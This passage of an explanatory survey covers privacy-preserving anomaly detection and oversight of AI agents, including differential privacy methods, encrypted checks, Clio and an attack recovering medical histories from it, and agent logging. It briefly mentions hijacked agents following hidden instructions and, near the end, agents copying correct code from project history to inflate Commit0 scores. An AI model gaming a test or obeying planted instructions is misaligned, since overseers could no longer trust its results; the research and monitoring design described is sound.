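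Counting anomalies privately is harder when whether a record is anomalous depends on other people's records. Okada, Fukuchi and colleagues (2015), in *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers*, call outlier detection and privacy "intrinsically conflicting tasks" and therefore release only aggregate facts. They define a record as an outlier if fewer than k others lie within distance r of it. Moving one record can leave several others without enough neighbours, turning them into outliers. With two measures per person, such as files opened and messages sent, the count can change by as much as 5k + 1, which is 51 for k = 10. The upper bound on this change grows exponentially with the number of measures, and noise large enough to hide such a change would obscure the count.

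Okada and colleagues reduce the noise by basing it on how much the count could change in databases close to the real one, instead of in the worst possible database. In return, they accept a slightly weaker guarantee, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the definition. Their second query reports which combinations of measures contain the most outliers. The firm might learn that many of today's anomalies involve night-time mail to new addresses, and could tighten the rule on such mail for every agent.

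### Privacy for everyone except targets

Another approach is to leave targets out of the privacy guarantee. *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) considers an agency that starts from one known terrorist and follows phone calls and messages to find others. Each person's private data are their contacts. The agency can investigate someone to find out whether they are a target, but it doesn't have the resources to investigate everyone.

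Even a list that contains only real targets can expose an innocent person. Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* gives the example of somebody with a rare, stigmatised disease who has talked about it with an uncle who specialises in the disease and with a doctor in their small town. If the authorities arrest both doctors for fraud related to the disease, neighbours may work out that this person connects them and has the disease.

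Kearns and colleagues define protected differential privacy with the same inequality as before, but D and D′ must contain the same targets and may differ only in the contacts of one protected person. The guarantee doesn't hide who is a target, or which targets are in contact with each other. Their search works as follows:

1. Investigate every contact of the known target.
2. Whenever a contact turns out to be a target, investigate that person's contacts too, and continue until no known target has an uninvestigated contact.
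3. To find a separate cell of targets, score everybody else by how many contacts they share with the known targets.
4. Add Laplace noise to each score, then investigate people from the highest noisy score downwards until another target turns up.
5. Repeat from step 1 with the new target, and report only confirmed targets.

The first two steps need no noise. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, proves that these steps have ε = 0. The list contains every target connected to the first through other targets, and nobody else, so a protected person's contacts can't affect it, though they can affect whom the agency investigates. Only the jump to a new cell depends on protected people's contacts. Finding k cells takes k − 1 jumps, so the total privacy loss is (k − 1)ε, however many people the agency investigates.

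They tested the search on two real networks, one of 235,710 film actors and one of 956,043 scientific authors. Neither contained any targets, so they created some by simulating an infection that spread at random from one person and then making some of the infected immune, which broke the rest into separate cells. Each new cell used ε = 0.05 of the privacy budget. When one cell was much larger than the others, the private search found nearly as many targets as the same search without noise, and e^ε levelled off at about 1.17. The private search fell further behind when the targets formed several medium-sized cells. When all the cells were small, both searches found few targets.

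Stolen accounts at the firm would probably resemble the last case, because thieves who buy passwords have no reason to choose employees who write to each other. The search is better suited to an attack that spreads by mail from one agent to the next.

This approach avoids the limit on detection because the definition never compares a database in which the accountant is a target with one in which the accountant isn't. But it protects people only from those who see the final list. Kearns and colleagues point out that an agency could investigate everybody, publish the targets, and satisfy their definition perfectly, with ε = 0. The firm could likewise read all 10,000 employees' mail every night and satisfy the definition, as long as it released only the list of targets.

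In an account published by the Association of American Universities, Roth says the aim is "as little intrusion as possible while still being able to catch terrorists". The definition doesn't measure that intrusion. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their method as a trade-off between the two kinds of privacy, since more noise reveals less about people's contacts but leads to more investigations of innocent people. They also assume that nobody notices the investigations, which isn't true if an agency interviews somebody's colleagues and so reveals its interest in that person.

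### Less privacy for unusual records

In that work, a separate investigation determines who is a target. An anomaly detector usually has only the data, and whether a record is an anomaly depends on everyone else's records. Asif and colleagues designed sensitive privacy for this situation. They call a record an anomaly if at most β records, including itself, lie within distance r of it. A record is sensitive if it is normal, or if adding or removing at most k records would make it normal. Sensitive records get the full differential privacy guarantee. For other records, the guarantee is gradually weaker the more unusual they are.

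The program can then be accurate about extreme anomalies. If B records lie within distance r of an anomaly that isn't sensitive, the program gives the wrong answer about it with a probability of at most

e^(−ε(β + 1 − k − B))

If β = 100, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, and nobody else's day resembles the accountant's (so B = 1), the error is at most e^(−9), or about 0.01%, compared with 47.5% for the best possible differentially private program. If 94 other employees had similar days, the accountant's day would still be an anomaly, but it would be close enough to normal to be sensitive, and the error would rise to 47.5%.

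Asif and colleagues compared the two kinds of program on five datasets. At ε = 0.1, three of them gave these results:

| Dataset | Records | Anomalies caught with differential privacy | Anomalies caught with sensitive privacy | Correct flags with sensitive privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card transactions | 284,807 | 52.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Mammography | 11,183 | 52.5% | 99.8% | 20% |
| Thyroid | 3,772 | 52.5% | 89.9% | 31% |

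The method works best on large datasets, because they allow a large β. In the two smaller datasets, most of the flags were wrong. The "anomalies" here are only records that meet the statistical definition, so the first row doesn't mean that the program caught 99.7% of credit card fraud.

An overseer who wants to screen a whole workforce faces a further problem, because the guarantee covers one question about one record, and the privacy loss from questions about similar records adds up. If 1,000 employees have similar days and the firm asks about each of them, a total of ε = 1 leaves 0.001 per question in the worst case. The error for an employee with no neighbours then rises from 0.01% to about 46%. Asif and colleagues describe identifying a single anomaly as a first step and leave finding all of them to later work.

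People with the most unusual records lose the most privacy, whether or not they've done anything wrong. At the firm, these would include the archivist and anyone who works at night.

### Protecting the people used for comparison

An analyst usually wants to know why the monitor flagged somebody, and the explanation can expose other people. PCOR, a system designed by Shafieinejad and colleagues, deals with outliers that stand out only within some group, which they call the context. For example, a company's profit might look normal among all companies but unusual among media companies with fewer than 2,000 employees.

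One example is a lawyer whose salary stands out most among the lawyers and chief executives in one Ottawa district. If a reader knows that only one chief executive lives there, publishing this context reveals that the chief executive is in the data too.

PCOR therefore chooses the context partly at random. It considers only contexts in which the person really is an outlier, and gives each one a usefulness score u, such as the number of people it covers. The probability of choosing a context is proportional to

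e^(εu / (2Δu))

where Δu is the most that one person's record can change the score. The most useful contexts are the likeliest choices, but the choice doesn't reveal much about anyone else's record.

The guarantee compares only databases in which the same contexts are valid for the outlier, so it doesn't cover cases where adding one person would make a context invalid. The outlier gets no protection, since Shafieinejad and colleagues assume that the overseer has a legitimate reason to name that person. On 50,000 records with ε = 0.2, PCOR kept 90% of the maximum usefulness. An efficient search through the contexts took 37 minutes, compared with three days for scoring every one.

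At the firm, this would protect the colleagues whose records make the accountant look unusual by comparison. It wouldn't reduce the number of employees the monitor flags or how much it reveals about them.

### When private training improves detection

Differential privacy can also make a detector better. *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019) considers the case where a few attacks are mixed into the records of "normal" behaviour. A neural network trained on those records can memorise the attacks and then treat similar ones as normal.

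Private training makes this less likely. At each step of training, the software limits how much any one example can change the model (called clipping), then adds random noise. The model still learns patterns shared by thousands of examples but learns little from rare ones.

Du and colleagues trained a model to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits, with some images of letters mixed in as outliers. The model should reconstruct the letters badly, which makes them detectable. They scored detection out of 100, combining the share of outliers caught with the share of flags that were correct. When letters made up 10% of the training data, ordinary training scored 72 and training with privacy noise scored up to 97. When letters made up only 0.1%, ordinary training scored 99.9, and heavy noise lowered this to 90. Noise therefore helps most when the training data are badly contaminated,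 but too much of it stops the model from learning what is normal.

They also tested the method on logs from a large file system, with 16,838 abnormal sessions and 553,366 normal ones. They compared it with the best published results of DeepLog, an existing detector:

| Training | Missed anomalies | False alarms | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 619 | 833 | 96.3% | 0.15% |
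| DeepLog with more noise | 383 | 762 | 97.7% | 0.14% |
| DeepLog with less noise | 123 | 1,040 | 99.3% | 0.19% |

Some of the benefit comes from clipping, which provides no differential privacy without noise. In a third experiment, Du and colleagues planted examples meant to teach an image classifier a hidden fault. With 1% of the training data poisoned, clipping alone raised the detection score from 27 to 92, and adding noise raised it only to 95. Some of their noise levels were also low enough to give almost no formal privacy. An overseer can't assume that settings which improve detection also protect anyone's privacy.

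A detection rate of 99.3% with 0.19% false alarms would need ε of at least 6.3 if the flags themselves had to be private. The results are consistent with this limit because the guarantee covers only the training records. Changing one of those records barely changes the model. When the model scores a new session, it reads that session without noise, so a change in the session can change the score completely. The same is true if the overseer later scores a training record, because the software then reads that record again in full. Du and colleagues state that they do not protect the privacy of data at the detection stage.

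*Achieving differential privacy for k-nearest neighbors based outlier detection by data partitioning* (Rauch, Olatunji and Khosla, 2021) makes the same split with a simpler detector. The detector divides the range of possible behaviour into a grid, counts the past records in each cell and adds noise to the counts. To score a new record, it starts from that record's cell and works outwards until it has counted k past records. The further it has to go, the more unusual the record is. The paper reports results close to those of ordinary detectors, although the past records must contain only normal behaviour.

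This arrangement suits the department baselines from the earlier calculations. Suppose the firm averages the daily file openings of 100 accountants, and counts anything above 200 as 200. One person can change the average by at most 200 / 100 = 2. At ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 2, which keeps the published average within 6 files of the true one 95% of the time. The firm could publish that average every few months without revealing much about any one accountant. For a team of five, the noise scale would be 40, as large as the accountant's usual daily total. A personal baseline covers only one person, so noise that hid the employee's history would also make the baseline useless.

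### Who counts as protected

All these methods except publishing only aggregates leave somebody's data outside the guarantee, and somebody has to decide whose. Kearns and colleagues leave that choice to law, policy or the people themselves, and assume that investigations always reach the right conclusion. At the firm, some would not. If an analyst wrongly concludes that the accountant is a thief, the accountant appears on the list and loses the protection meant for innocent employees.

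With sensitive privacy, whoever sets β, r and k decides whose records are protected. A larger k protects more people, but once k reaches β + 1 every record is sensitive, which brings back the original limit on detection. Asif and colleagues argue that European data protection law allows people to lose privacy over illegal activity. That argument justifies exposing a thief, but not someone who merely works unusual hours. Rauch and colleagues describe an alternative definition by Lui and Pass that gives unusual records more protection than typical ones. It suits an overseer who publishes statistics, but not one who is trying to find the unusual records.

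An overseer may also have to decide which records to add noise to before it knows which are harmless. As Mohammady, Wang and colleagues point out in *DPOAD* (2022), a firm that sends its logs to an outside security company can't add noise only to the harmless records, because it is paying that company to identify them.

Sorting people into protected people and targets works badly when an agent is hijacked, because the agent's owner is a victim. Suppose attackers hijack the agents of two employees who have been writing to each other about forming a union. If the firm treats both accounts as targets, protected differential privacy no longer covers the link between them, although neither employee has done anything wrong. The firm could apply the target label only to what each agent did after the hijacking and keep the earlier messages protected, but it would first have to work out when the attack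 began.

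## What private detection systems have lost in tests

The limit on flagging one person applies only when the flag itself has to be differentially private. Most tested systems avoid it by hiding something else, such as the raw log or the names in it, from someone other than the analyst who receives the flags. Hiding data with noise usually lowers accuracy, while encrypting it mostly adds computing time.

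### Noise added before the data leave

Suppose the firm with 10,000 agents hires an outside security company to look for hijacked ones, but doesn't want the company to see its real logs. Mohammady and colleagues designed DPOAD for this arrangement. The firm and the company work out over several rounds which records are probably harmless:

1. The firm turns a batch of its log into counts, such as how many agents opened 40 to 50 files in an hour. It adds heavy noise to the counts and sends them.
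2. The company estimates from the noisy counts how common each value is. It gives rare values high anomaly scores and sends the scores back.
3. The firm uses the scores to convert its next batch, so that unusual values end up far from common ones. It then adds only enough noise to hide the common values, converts the result back into counts and sends it.
4. The company looks for anomalies, updates its scores and returns them for the next round.

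DPOAD uses a weaker guarantee called random differential privacy, which may fail for a small share of possible databases. Ordinary records get nearly full protection and anomalies get little.

One of the four public datasets in the test was KDD Cup 99, with 494,021 connections from a simulated military network. At ε = 1, DPOAD did much better than two simpler ways of adding noise:

| Method | Correct flags, round 1 | Correct flags, round 6 | Anomalies found, round 1 | Anomalies found, round 6 |
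|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Laplace noise | 0% | 37% | 0% | 11% |
| Noise based on sampled data (Pain-Free) | 33% | 64% | 4% | 17% |
| DPOAD | 42% | 81% | 36% | 67% |

A flag counts as "correct" here if the same detector also raised it without noise. After six rounds, DPOAD had lost a third of the original detector's flags, and about a fifth of its own were flags the original detector had not raised. The original detector could be wrong too. If it caught 75% of real attacks and the noise removed its flags at random, DPOAD would catch about 50% (0.67 × 0.75).

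Amazon Web Services has tried using noise to protect the commands that run on a customer's computer, which can contain passwords and file names. *PASTRAL*, by Ji, Erdemir and colleagues, describes a system in which the customer's computer turns a series of commands into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning and structure. The computer adds noise to the embeddings and sends only the noisy numbers to the security provider. The provider's model is trained to reconstruct the numbers for harmless commands, and flags any that it reconstructs badly.

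Ji and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 50%. PASTRAL scored 99% with light noise, 97% with about twice as much and 90% with 2.7 times as much. The comparison starts from a version that already has some noise, so it doesn't show the full drop in AUC from adding noise.

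These three results also provide little evidence about privacy. The guarantee is (ε, δ)-differential privacy, where researchers normally make the added term δ tiny, because with δ = 1 the inequality holds for any program, even one that publishes everything. The settings behind these results have δ between 0.5 and 1. PASTRAL adds noise to two embeddings of the same commands, and by Ji and colleagues' own theorem the δ values for the two embeddings add up. The total is therefore at least 1, so none of these settings guarantees any privacy.

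The standard deviation of the noise, when one record can change the embedding by at most 1, is

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε = 0.75 and a more usual δ of 0.00001, σ would be about 6.5, or 3.6 times the heaviest noise in the comparison, which had already lowered the AUC to 90%. Lighter noise might still make the commands hard to recover in practice, but Ji and colleagues don't report trying to recover them.

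The same noise can ruin one detector and barely affect another. Ezzeddine, Saad and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy for Anomaly Detection*, added noise to the training data of two common detectors. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags records that end up alone after a few splits. Local outlier factor flags records whose surroundings are emptier than those of their neighbours. With Laplace noise, the AUC changed as follows:

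| Detector | Dataset | No noise | ε = 5 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Mammography | 74% | 73% | 72% | 66% | 53% |
| Isolation forest | Thyroid disease | 89% | 54% | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| Isolation forest | Bank customers | 64% | 58% | 57% | 52% | 52% |
| Local outlier factor | Mammography | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 66% |
| Local outlier factor | Thyroid disease | 56% | 56% | 56% | 53% | 51% |
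| Local outlier factor | Bank customers | 59% | 59% | 59% | 59% | 59% |

On the thyroid data, the isolation forest's accuracy fell from 89% to little better than chance at ε = 5, even though that is a weak privacy guarantee. Local outlier factor looks much more robust, but its accuracy on two of the datasets was already low without privacy protection. The mammography results are better evidence of its robustness, because both detectors started at 74% and only the isolation forest got worse at ε = 0.1.

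Noise also changed the explanations for flags. Ezzeddine and colleagues used SHAP, a standard method that divides an anomaly score among the measures that produced it. At ε = 0.01, the isolation forest's explanations had almost nothing in common with the originals. Local outlier factor's explanations stayed similar down to ε = 0.1. At the firm, a wrong explanation could send an analyst to check an agent's night-time mail when the payroll file had raised the score.

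### Checking payments across banks

Sometimes no single organisation has enough information to detect an attack. An international payment network sees every payment but knows little about the customers. Their banks have that information, but each bank sees only the payments it handles. Privacy rules prevent the network and the banks from pooling their records.

Vos, Pentyala and colleagues, in *Privacy-Preserving Membership Queries for Federated Anomaly Detection*, propose a way for the network to ask both banks one question about a payment: do the names, addresses and account numbers match accounts in good standing? Each bank first gives the network an encrypted list of its accounts. A check then works like this:

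1. The network looks up the sender's details in one bank's list and the recipient's in the other's. Each lookup produces an encrypted zero if the details match, and an encrypted random value if they don't.
2. The network adds the two results. It and the banks then multiply the sum by secret random numbers.
3. They decrypt the product together. A zero means that both sets of details match, and any other value shows only that something is wrong.

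The network doesn't learn which bank's records disagreed, and the banks don't learn which customers it asked about. The proof assumes that everyone follows the procedure and that the two banks don't collude.

Vos and colleagues tested the system on synthetic payments supplied by SWIFT, the payment network. They trained models on about three million payments and tested them on another million, of which 1,279 were anomalous. They scored the models by AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots the share of flags that are correct against the share of anomalies found. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.001 on these data.

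| Model | Privacy of training data | AUPRC without bank check | AUPRC with bank check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 0.943 | 0.964 |
| Logistic regression | ε = 5 | 0.915 | 0.935 |
| Logistic regression | ε = 1 | 0.908 | 0.925 |
| Logistic regression | ε = 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.892 |
| Random forest | None | 0.963 | 0.979 |
| Random forest | ε = 5 | 0.669 | 0.743 |
| Random forest | ε = 1 | 0.645 | 0.727 |
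| Random forest | ε = 0.5 | 0.648 | 0.716 |

The bank check improved every model. Encrypting it did not reduce accuracy, because the result is virtually certain to match what the banks would get by comparing their records openly. The losses came from differentially private training. With the bank check and ε = 1, logistic regression lost 0.04 and the random forest lost 0.25. The forest lost more because private training sets its thresholds at random, so that they don't depend on the data, and well-chosen thresholds were important for classifying these payments.

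The system is practical to run. A bank with about 250,000 accounts needs 90 seconds to prepare its list, and each check uses about 80 milliseconds of the network's computing time.

However, a thief who pays from a real account will pass the check until the bank notices the theft, because all the details match. The firm has the same problem with stolen accounts. It could still use such a check to ask other firms whether an outside address has appeared in an attack, without revealing whom its employees write to.

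### Computing on encrypted records

The payment network performs only one simple comparison on encrypted data. Homomorphic encryption allows longer calculations, so a cloud company can run a whole detector on records it can't read. The detector's output is encrypted too, and only the owner of the records has the key. Unlike confidential computing, this doesn't require anyone to trust a chip maker.

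Acir, Onur and Boutaba, in *Privacy-Preserving User Abnormal Behavior Detection in 5G Networks*, tested private detection for mobile phone operators. They trained small neural networks on unencrypted traffic records, then ran them on both encrypted and unencrypted ones. Accuracy was 77.6% either way. The average run took 653 milliseconds with encryption and 103 without. Per record, encryption made the calculation about five times slower.

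But homomorphic encryption greatly restricts what a detector can do. The calculation can add and multiply encrypted numbers, but its next step can't depend on their values, which rules out some standard parts of neural networks. Each multiplication also adds a little error, and after too many, nobody can decrypt the result. The networks therefore had only five or seven layers and up to about 1,200 parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with billions in modern language models.

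The fivefold slowdown compares the same tiny network with and without encryption, so it doesn't account for any accuracy the operator loses by giving up a larger one. That loss may be small on these data, since the best earlier method, which ran without encryption, was only 62.6% accurate. Acir and colleagues still consider their system too slow for real-time use and recommend it for analysing past records.

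The test also provides little evidence about detecting one person's behaviour, because each synthetic record gives the combined traffic of a group, such as all the phones on one type of subscription in one area. The firm could use the method to check how many files each agent opens an hour, but not to run a language model that looks for hidden instructions in an email.

### Removing names first

An overseer could remove personal details from the text before a language model reads it. Privacy Filter, a free model that OpenAI (2026) released in April, finds names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so it can mask these details before the text leaves the device.

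How well it works depends heavily on the text:

| Test | Personal details found | Masked text that was really personal |
|---|---|---|
| Main public benchmark | 98% | 94% |
| Passwords and keys in computer code | 97% | 75% |
| Legal and medical questions | 80% | 41% |
| Short examples with a clue before the detail | 86% | 95% |
| Short examples with a clue after the detail | 71% | 87% |
| Short examples with no clue | 58% | 82% |
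| Details with unusual spacing | 63% | 70% |
| Numbers spelled out in words | 67% | 72% |

The filter found 92% of phone numbers that followed a clue such as "my home number is", but only 32% of those that stood alone. This matters for security logs because they contain many bare values, although a column heading might serve as a clue. The filter was also less reliable in some languages. In one set of synthetic tests, it found 93% of the details in Portuguese and 80% in Hausa.

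The result for legal and medical questions understates the filter's performance, because that dataset labels only the writer's own details as personal. Masking anyone else's name therefore counted as an error. After OpenAI trained the filter on a tenth of the dataset's training examples, both figures rose to 96%.

Even a filter that finds 98% of details will miss many in a long record. Suppose it misses each mention of an employee's name with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. If the name appears 50 times, the chance that the filter masks every mention is

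0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

so the name would probably survive somewhere. Removing every mention might not be enough either, because anyone at the firm knows who looks after the archive. OpenAI states that Privacy Filter isn't an anonymisation tool and recommends using it with other safeguards.

OpenAI's tests measure how many details the filter misses, but not how much worse a monitor performs on the masked text. It could perform considerably worse, because the filter can mask details that analysts use to recognise attackers. These include private network addresses and, sometimes, file fingerprints and other harmless strings that look like passwords. If the filter replaces every address with the same label, the monitor can't tell thirty files sent to one outside address from thirty files sent to thirty customers. Giving each address its own pseudonym would solve this, but it would also bring back the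 record of whom each employee writes to.

### Learning what groups of users do

Anthropic's Clio doesn't try to make individual conversations safe to read. It describes what large groups of users do, so that analysts don't need to read the conversations at all. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. **Extract facets.** An AI model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Ordinary software adds simple facts, such as the number of messages.
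2. **Cluster.** Software turns each answer into an embedding and groups similar ones with k-means. This method assigns each answer to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. **Summarise.** A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. **Drop small clusters.** Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
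5. **Audit.** A model reads the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information. This includes information that could identify a small group, such as a business with 15 people.

Clio then arranges thousands of clusters into broader categories for analysts to explore. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 conversations on known topics. Clio assigned them to the right categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. To test privacy, they ran it on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. These results show that Clio describes common topics well and rarely leaks private information by accident. The tests didn't measure how well it finds attacks, or how well it protects private information when somebody deliberately tries to extract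 it.

There is better evidence that Clio can find coordinated abuse. It found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and banned them. Clio also found a network using the same complex prompt to produce sexual role-play, and accounts reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it caught several cases that simpler tools that look for identical text would have missed.

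However, when Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it turns off some of the privacy protections. It keeps the small clusters, skips the audit and can link the results to individual accounts, though only a few authorised staff can see them. It needs the link because a cluster's description doesn't identify which accounts to ban. The privacy test therefore doesn't apply to the version of Clio that caught the spammers.

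Clio can also improve other monitors. Tamkin and colleagues had an AI model rate how worrying each conversation was, then compared the ratings with the flags from Anthropic's existing safety filters. The filters wrongly flagged clusters of job applications, programming questions related to security, and fights in Dungeons & Dragons. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. An overseer could use such findings to reduce false alarms without identifying any user.

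Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as one case of extreme misuse. At the firm, 40 agents that followed the same hidden instruction might form a visible cluster, but a single hijacked agent wouldn't stand out.

### Safeguards that can fail together

Clio protects privacy with several imperfect safeguards. If each of four safeguards independently failed 10% of the time, all four would fail together once in 10,000 times. But a deliberate attack can make them fail together, so tests on ordinary conversations may greatly underestimate the risk.

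Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked their own running copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical conversations with real ones from a public dataset, and assumed that the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attack recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations and was almost never wrong when it gave a confident answer. Automated audits missed major leaks. The attack worked less often when the system analysed more conversations, for example 100,000.

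Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, gave feedback on how feasible the attack would be, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. But it has also widened access through a pilot, presented in August 2026, that lets outside researchers study Claude usage with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. It published the resulting summaries. An outside audit for the pilot reported that testers were "unable to reidentify any users". Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider attacks by the researchers who now have access, or by people who know them. Their results show that the audit tested too narrow a range of attackers, but they attacked a copy of Clio with invented targets, so they haven't shown that anyone has extracted a real user's history from Clio itself.

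Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) protects the data with differential privacy. It adds noise when it groups the conversations and again when it counts keywords in each group. It releases only keywords that are common enough and builds its summaries from them. Anything a model writes using only differentially private results has the same guarantee, so Urania doesn't depend on a model following an instruction to leave out private details.

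Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a similar system, modelled on Clio, that lacks the privacy guarantee. The guarantee seems to have reduced the quality of general summaries only slightly. According to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a Google study that uses Urania, evaluators preferred Urania's summaries based on common keywords to the non-private ones. An attack meant to detect whether a particular conversation was in the data revealed little leakage. Google designed the system and reported these results, so an independent test would be more convincing.

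In the 2026 study, researchers applied Urania to requests for Google's Nano Banana image generator without being able to view users' images or conversations. They wrote that the guarantee makes it "impossible" for the language model to reveal sensitive data. This claim is too strong, because only ε = 0 would rule out any leak.

Neither Google paper tests whether Urania can find abuse. Urania would probably lose more when looking for abuse than when summarising general trends, because an attack by a few accounts may not produce enough common keywords to appear in a summary. If a large attack appeared, Google would still need information from elsewhere to find the accounts. At the firm, a summary might show that hundreds of agents were suddenly visiting the same unfamiliar website, which the security team could block for everyone.

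### Why the results can't be ranked

PASTRAL's AUC of 90% cannot be compared directly with the private payment model's AUPRC of 0.925, because random guessing scores 50% on AUC however rare the attacks are, but only about 0.001 on AUPRC with these payments. DPOAD's 67% measures agreement with another detector, Acir and colleagues' 77.6% is the share of correct answers across harmless and anomalous records together, and Clio's 94% measures how well it sorts topics.

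The values of ε aren't comparable either. In DPOAD, ε limits what the security company learns from the records it receives. In the payment system, it limits what the trained model reveals about past payments, but each new payment reaches the model without added noise.

Public test data may also make these methods look better than they would at a real firm. Half the items in PASTRAL's tests are malicious. On scripts, it caught 91.5% of the malicious ones and flagged 0.49% of the harmless ones, so more than 99% of its flags were right. If only 100 of a million scripts were malicious, PASTRAL would, with the same error rates, catch about 91 of them and flag about 4,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

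Some synthetic attacks are also too easy to recognise. In SWIFT's training data, every payment that involved two different currencies was anomalous, a rule that would work very badly on real international payments. A noisy model can still learn such an obvious pattern, so the test may understate how much noise would worsen detection on real data.

The medical datasets have a different weakness, because they contain no attackers who change their behaviour to avoid detection. Ji and colleagues included 106 disguised malicious samples, and PASTRAL flagged all of them, but the attackers hadn't designed them to defeat PASTRAL. The firm would get a more useful comparison by staging the same attacks in its own logs and testing each method at the same false alarm rate, with and without the privacy protection.

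| Method | What it hides, and from whom | Measured loss | Attacks it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOAD | Ordinary records, from an outside security company | A third of the original detector's flags on KDD Cup 99 at ε = 1 | Attacks that resemble common activity |
| PASTRAL | Commands, from a security provider | AUC fell from 99% to 90%, with no effective formal guarantee | Malicious code that a program downloads or assembles as it runs |
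| Noisy training data | Training records, from whoever builds or uses the detector | 0 to 35 percentage points of AUC at ε = 5 | Unusual records that the noise makes look ordinary |
| Encrypted bank checks with private training | Account records, from the network and other banks; past payments, from users of the model | None from encryption; 0.04 to 0.25 of AUPRC from noise at ε = 1 | Theft from a real account that the bank hasn't flagged |
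| Homomorphic encryption | Traffic records, from a cloud company | No accuracy; five to six times slower | Attacks that only a large model can recognise |
| Privacy Filter | Names and other details, from readers of the masked text | Effect on detection not measured; missed 2% to 42% of details in the main and short-example tests | Attacks that depend on a masked address or key |
| Clio with full privacy protections | Individual conversations, from analysts | 6% of synthetic conversations in the wrong category; effect on detection not measured | Rare attacks and those in small clusters |
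| Urania | Each conversation's contribution, from readers of the summaries | Little apparent loss in general summaries; effect on detection not measured | Attacks by one account or a small group |

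## Can an overseer watch the agent and not its user?

Monitoring AI agents seems to be a simpler way to protect privacy than using noise or encryption. The firm is checking whether software is misbehaving, and software has no private life. An analyst can see that an agent retried a failed search eleven times without embarrassing anyone.

Agents are also easier to observe than people, because every tool call passes through software that can record it. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists what agent logs can contain, including model and tool calls, messages between agents, inputs, results, and metadata such as timing. The firm can give each agent its own identifier so that nobody confuses its actions with the accountant's. It can also run agents on invented tasks to learn what normal behaviour looks like without recording any employee.

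### Whose data the log contains

An agent works on its user's behalf, so a complete log of what the accountant's agent does also contains the accountant's requests, files and correspondence. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out that agents may even make people easier to watch, because activities that used to be scattered now pass through the company that runs the agent.

Bystanders' data ends up in the log too. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to look up a friend, Bob, by his email address and save his complete profile. If a supplier emails the firm and blames a late invoice on surgery, that medical information ends up in the log of whichever agent reads the email.

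An agent's normal behaviour depends on who uses it. An accountant's agent opens more files at the end of a quarter because the accountant has more to do then, so a baseline for the agent describes the accountant's working habits. Recording the agent's identifier instead of the accountant's name barely helps if each agent serves one employee, because the identifier is then a pseudonym for that employee.

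### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues use "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They assess three ways of getting it, each of which can be more or less intrusive:

| Measure | Less intrusive version | More intrusive version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A label showing that some agent is involved | A unique code linked to a record of the agent's user, goal and permissions |
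| Real-time monitoring | Software checks actions against clear rules and stores nothing | Software combines the activity of many agents and tracks which ones interact |
| Activity log | Summaries, samples or significant actions only | Every input and output, kept for a long time |

The firm can choose which actions carry an identifier and who sees it. For example, it could attach one only to payments and show it only to the bank, which could then refuse payments from unidentified agents. If the agent showed the same identifier to every website it visited, the websites' operators could combine their records and reconstruct much of the employee's day.

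Real-time monitoring can stop an action before it does harm, but only if the software detects the problem immediately. This works well for enforcing spending limits or blocking forbidden tools. Harm that builds up slowly is harder to catch. Chan and colleagues give the example of a hiring agent whose bias shows only across many decisions. To find such effects, an overseer may have to keep an agent's logs long after it has stopped running and combine them with the logs of the agent that replaced it.

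One proposal is to limit both the detail and the number of records that each investigator can see. An investigator might start with totals, move on to records without names, and get a name only by showing a compelling need or obtaining an outside adjudicator's approval. These measures are proposed as options that need more research, not for immediate use.

### Building a baseline from invented tasks

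Some problems can be found in tests that involve no real users. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that picks out unusual agent behaviour for people to examine, without a list of known misbehaviours. People using the tool on runs of a programming test called Commit0 found that agents could copy the correct code from the project's history, which had inflated the scores of five models.

*PrivacyPeek* (2026) uses invented cases to test how much data an agent collects. It records each tool call and the data returned, then checks that data against a list the agent never sees. Before giving an agent access to real files, the firm could use a test like this to find out whether it opens personnel files while reconciling invoices.

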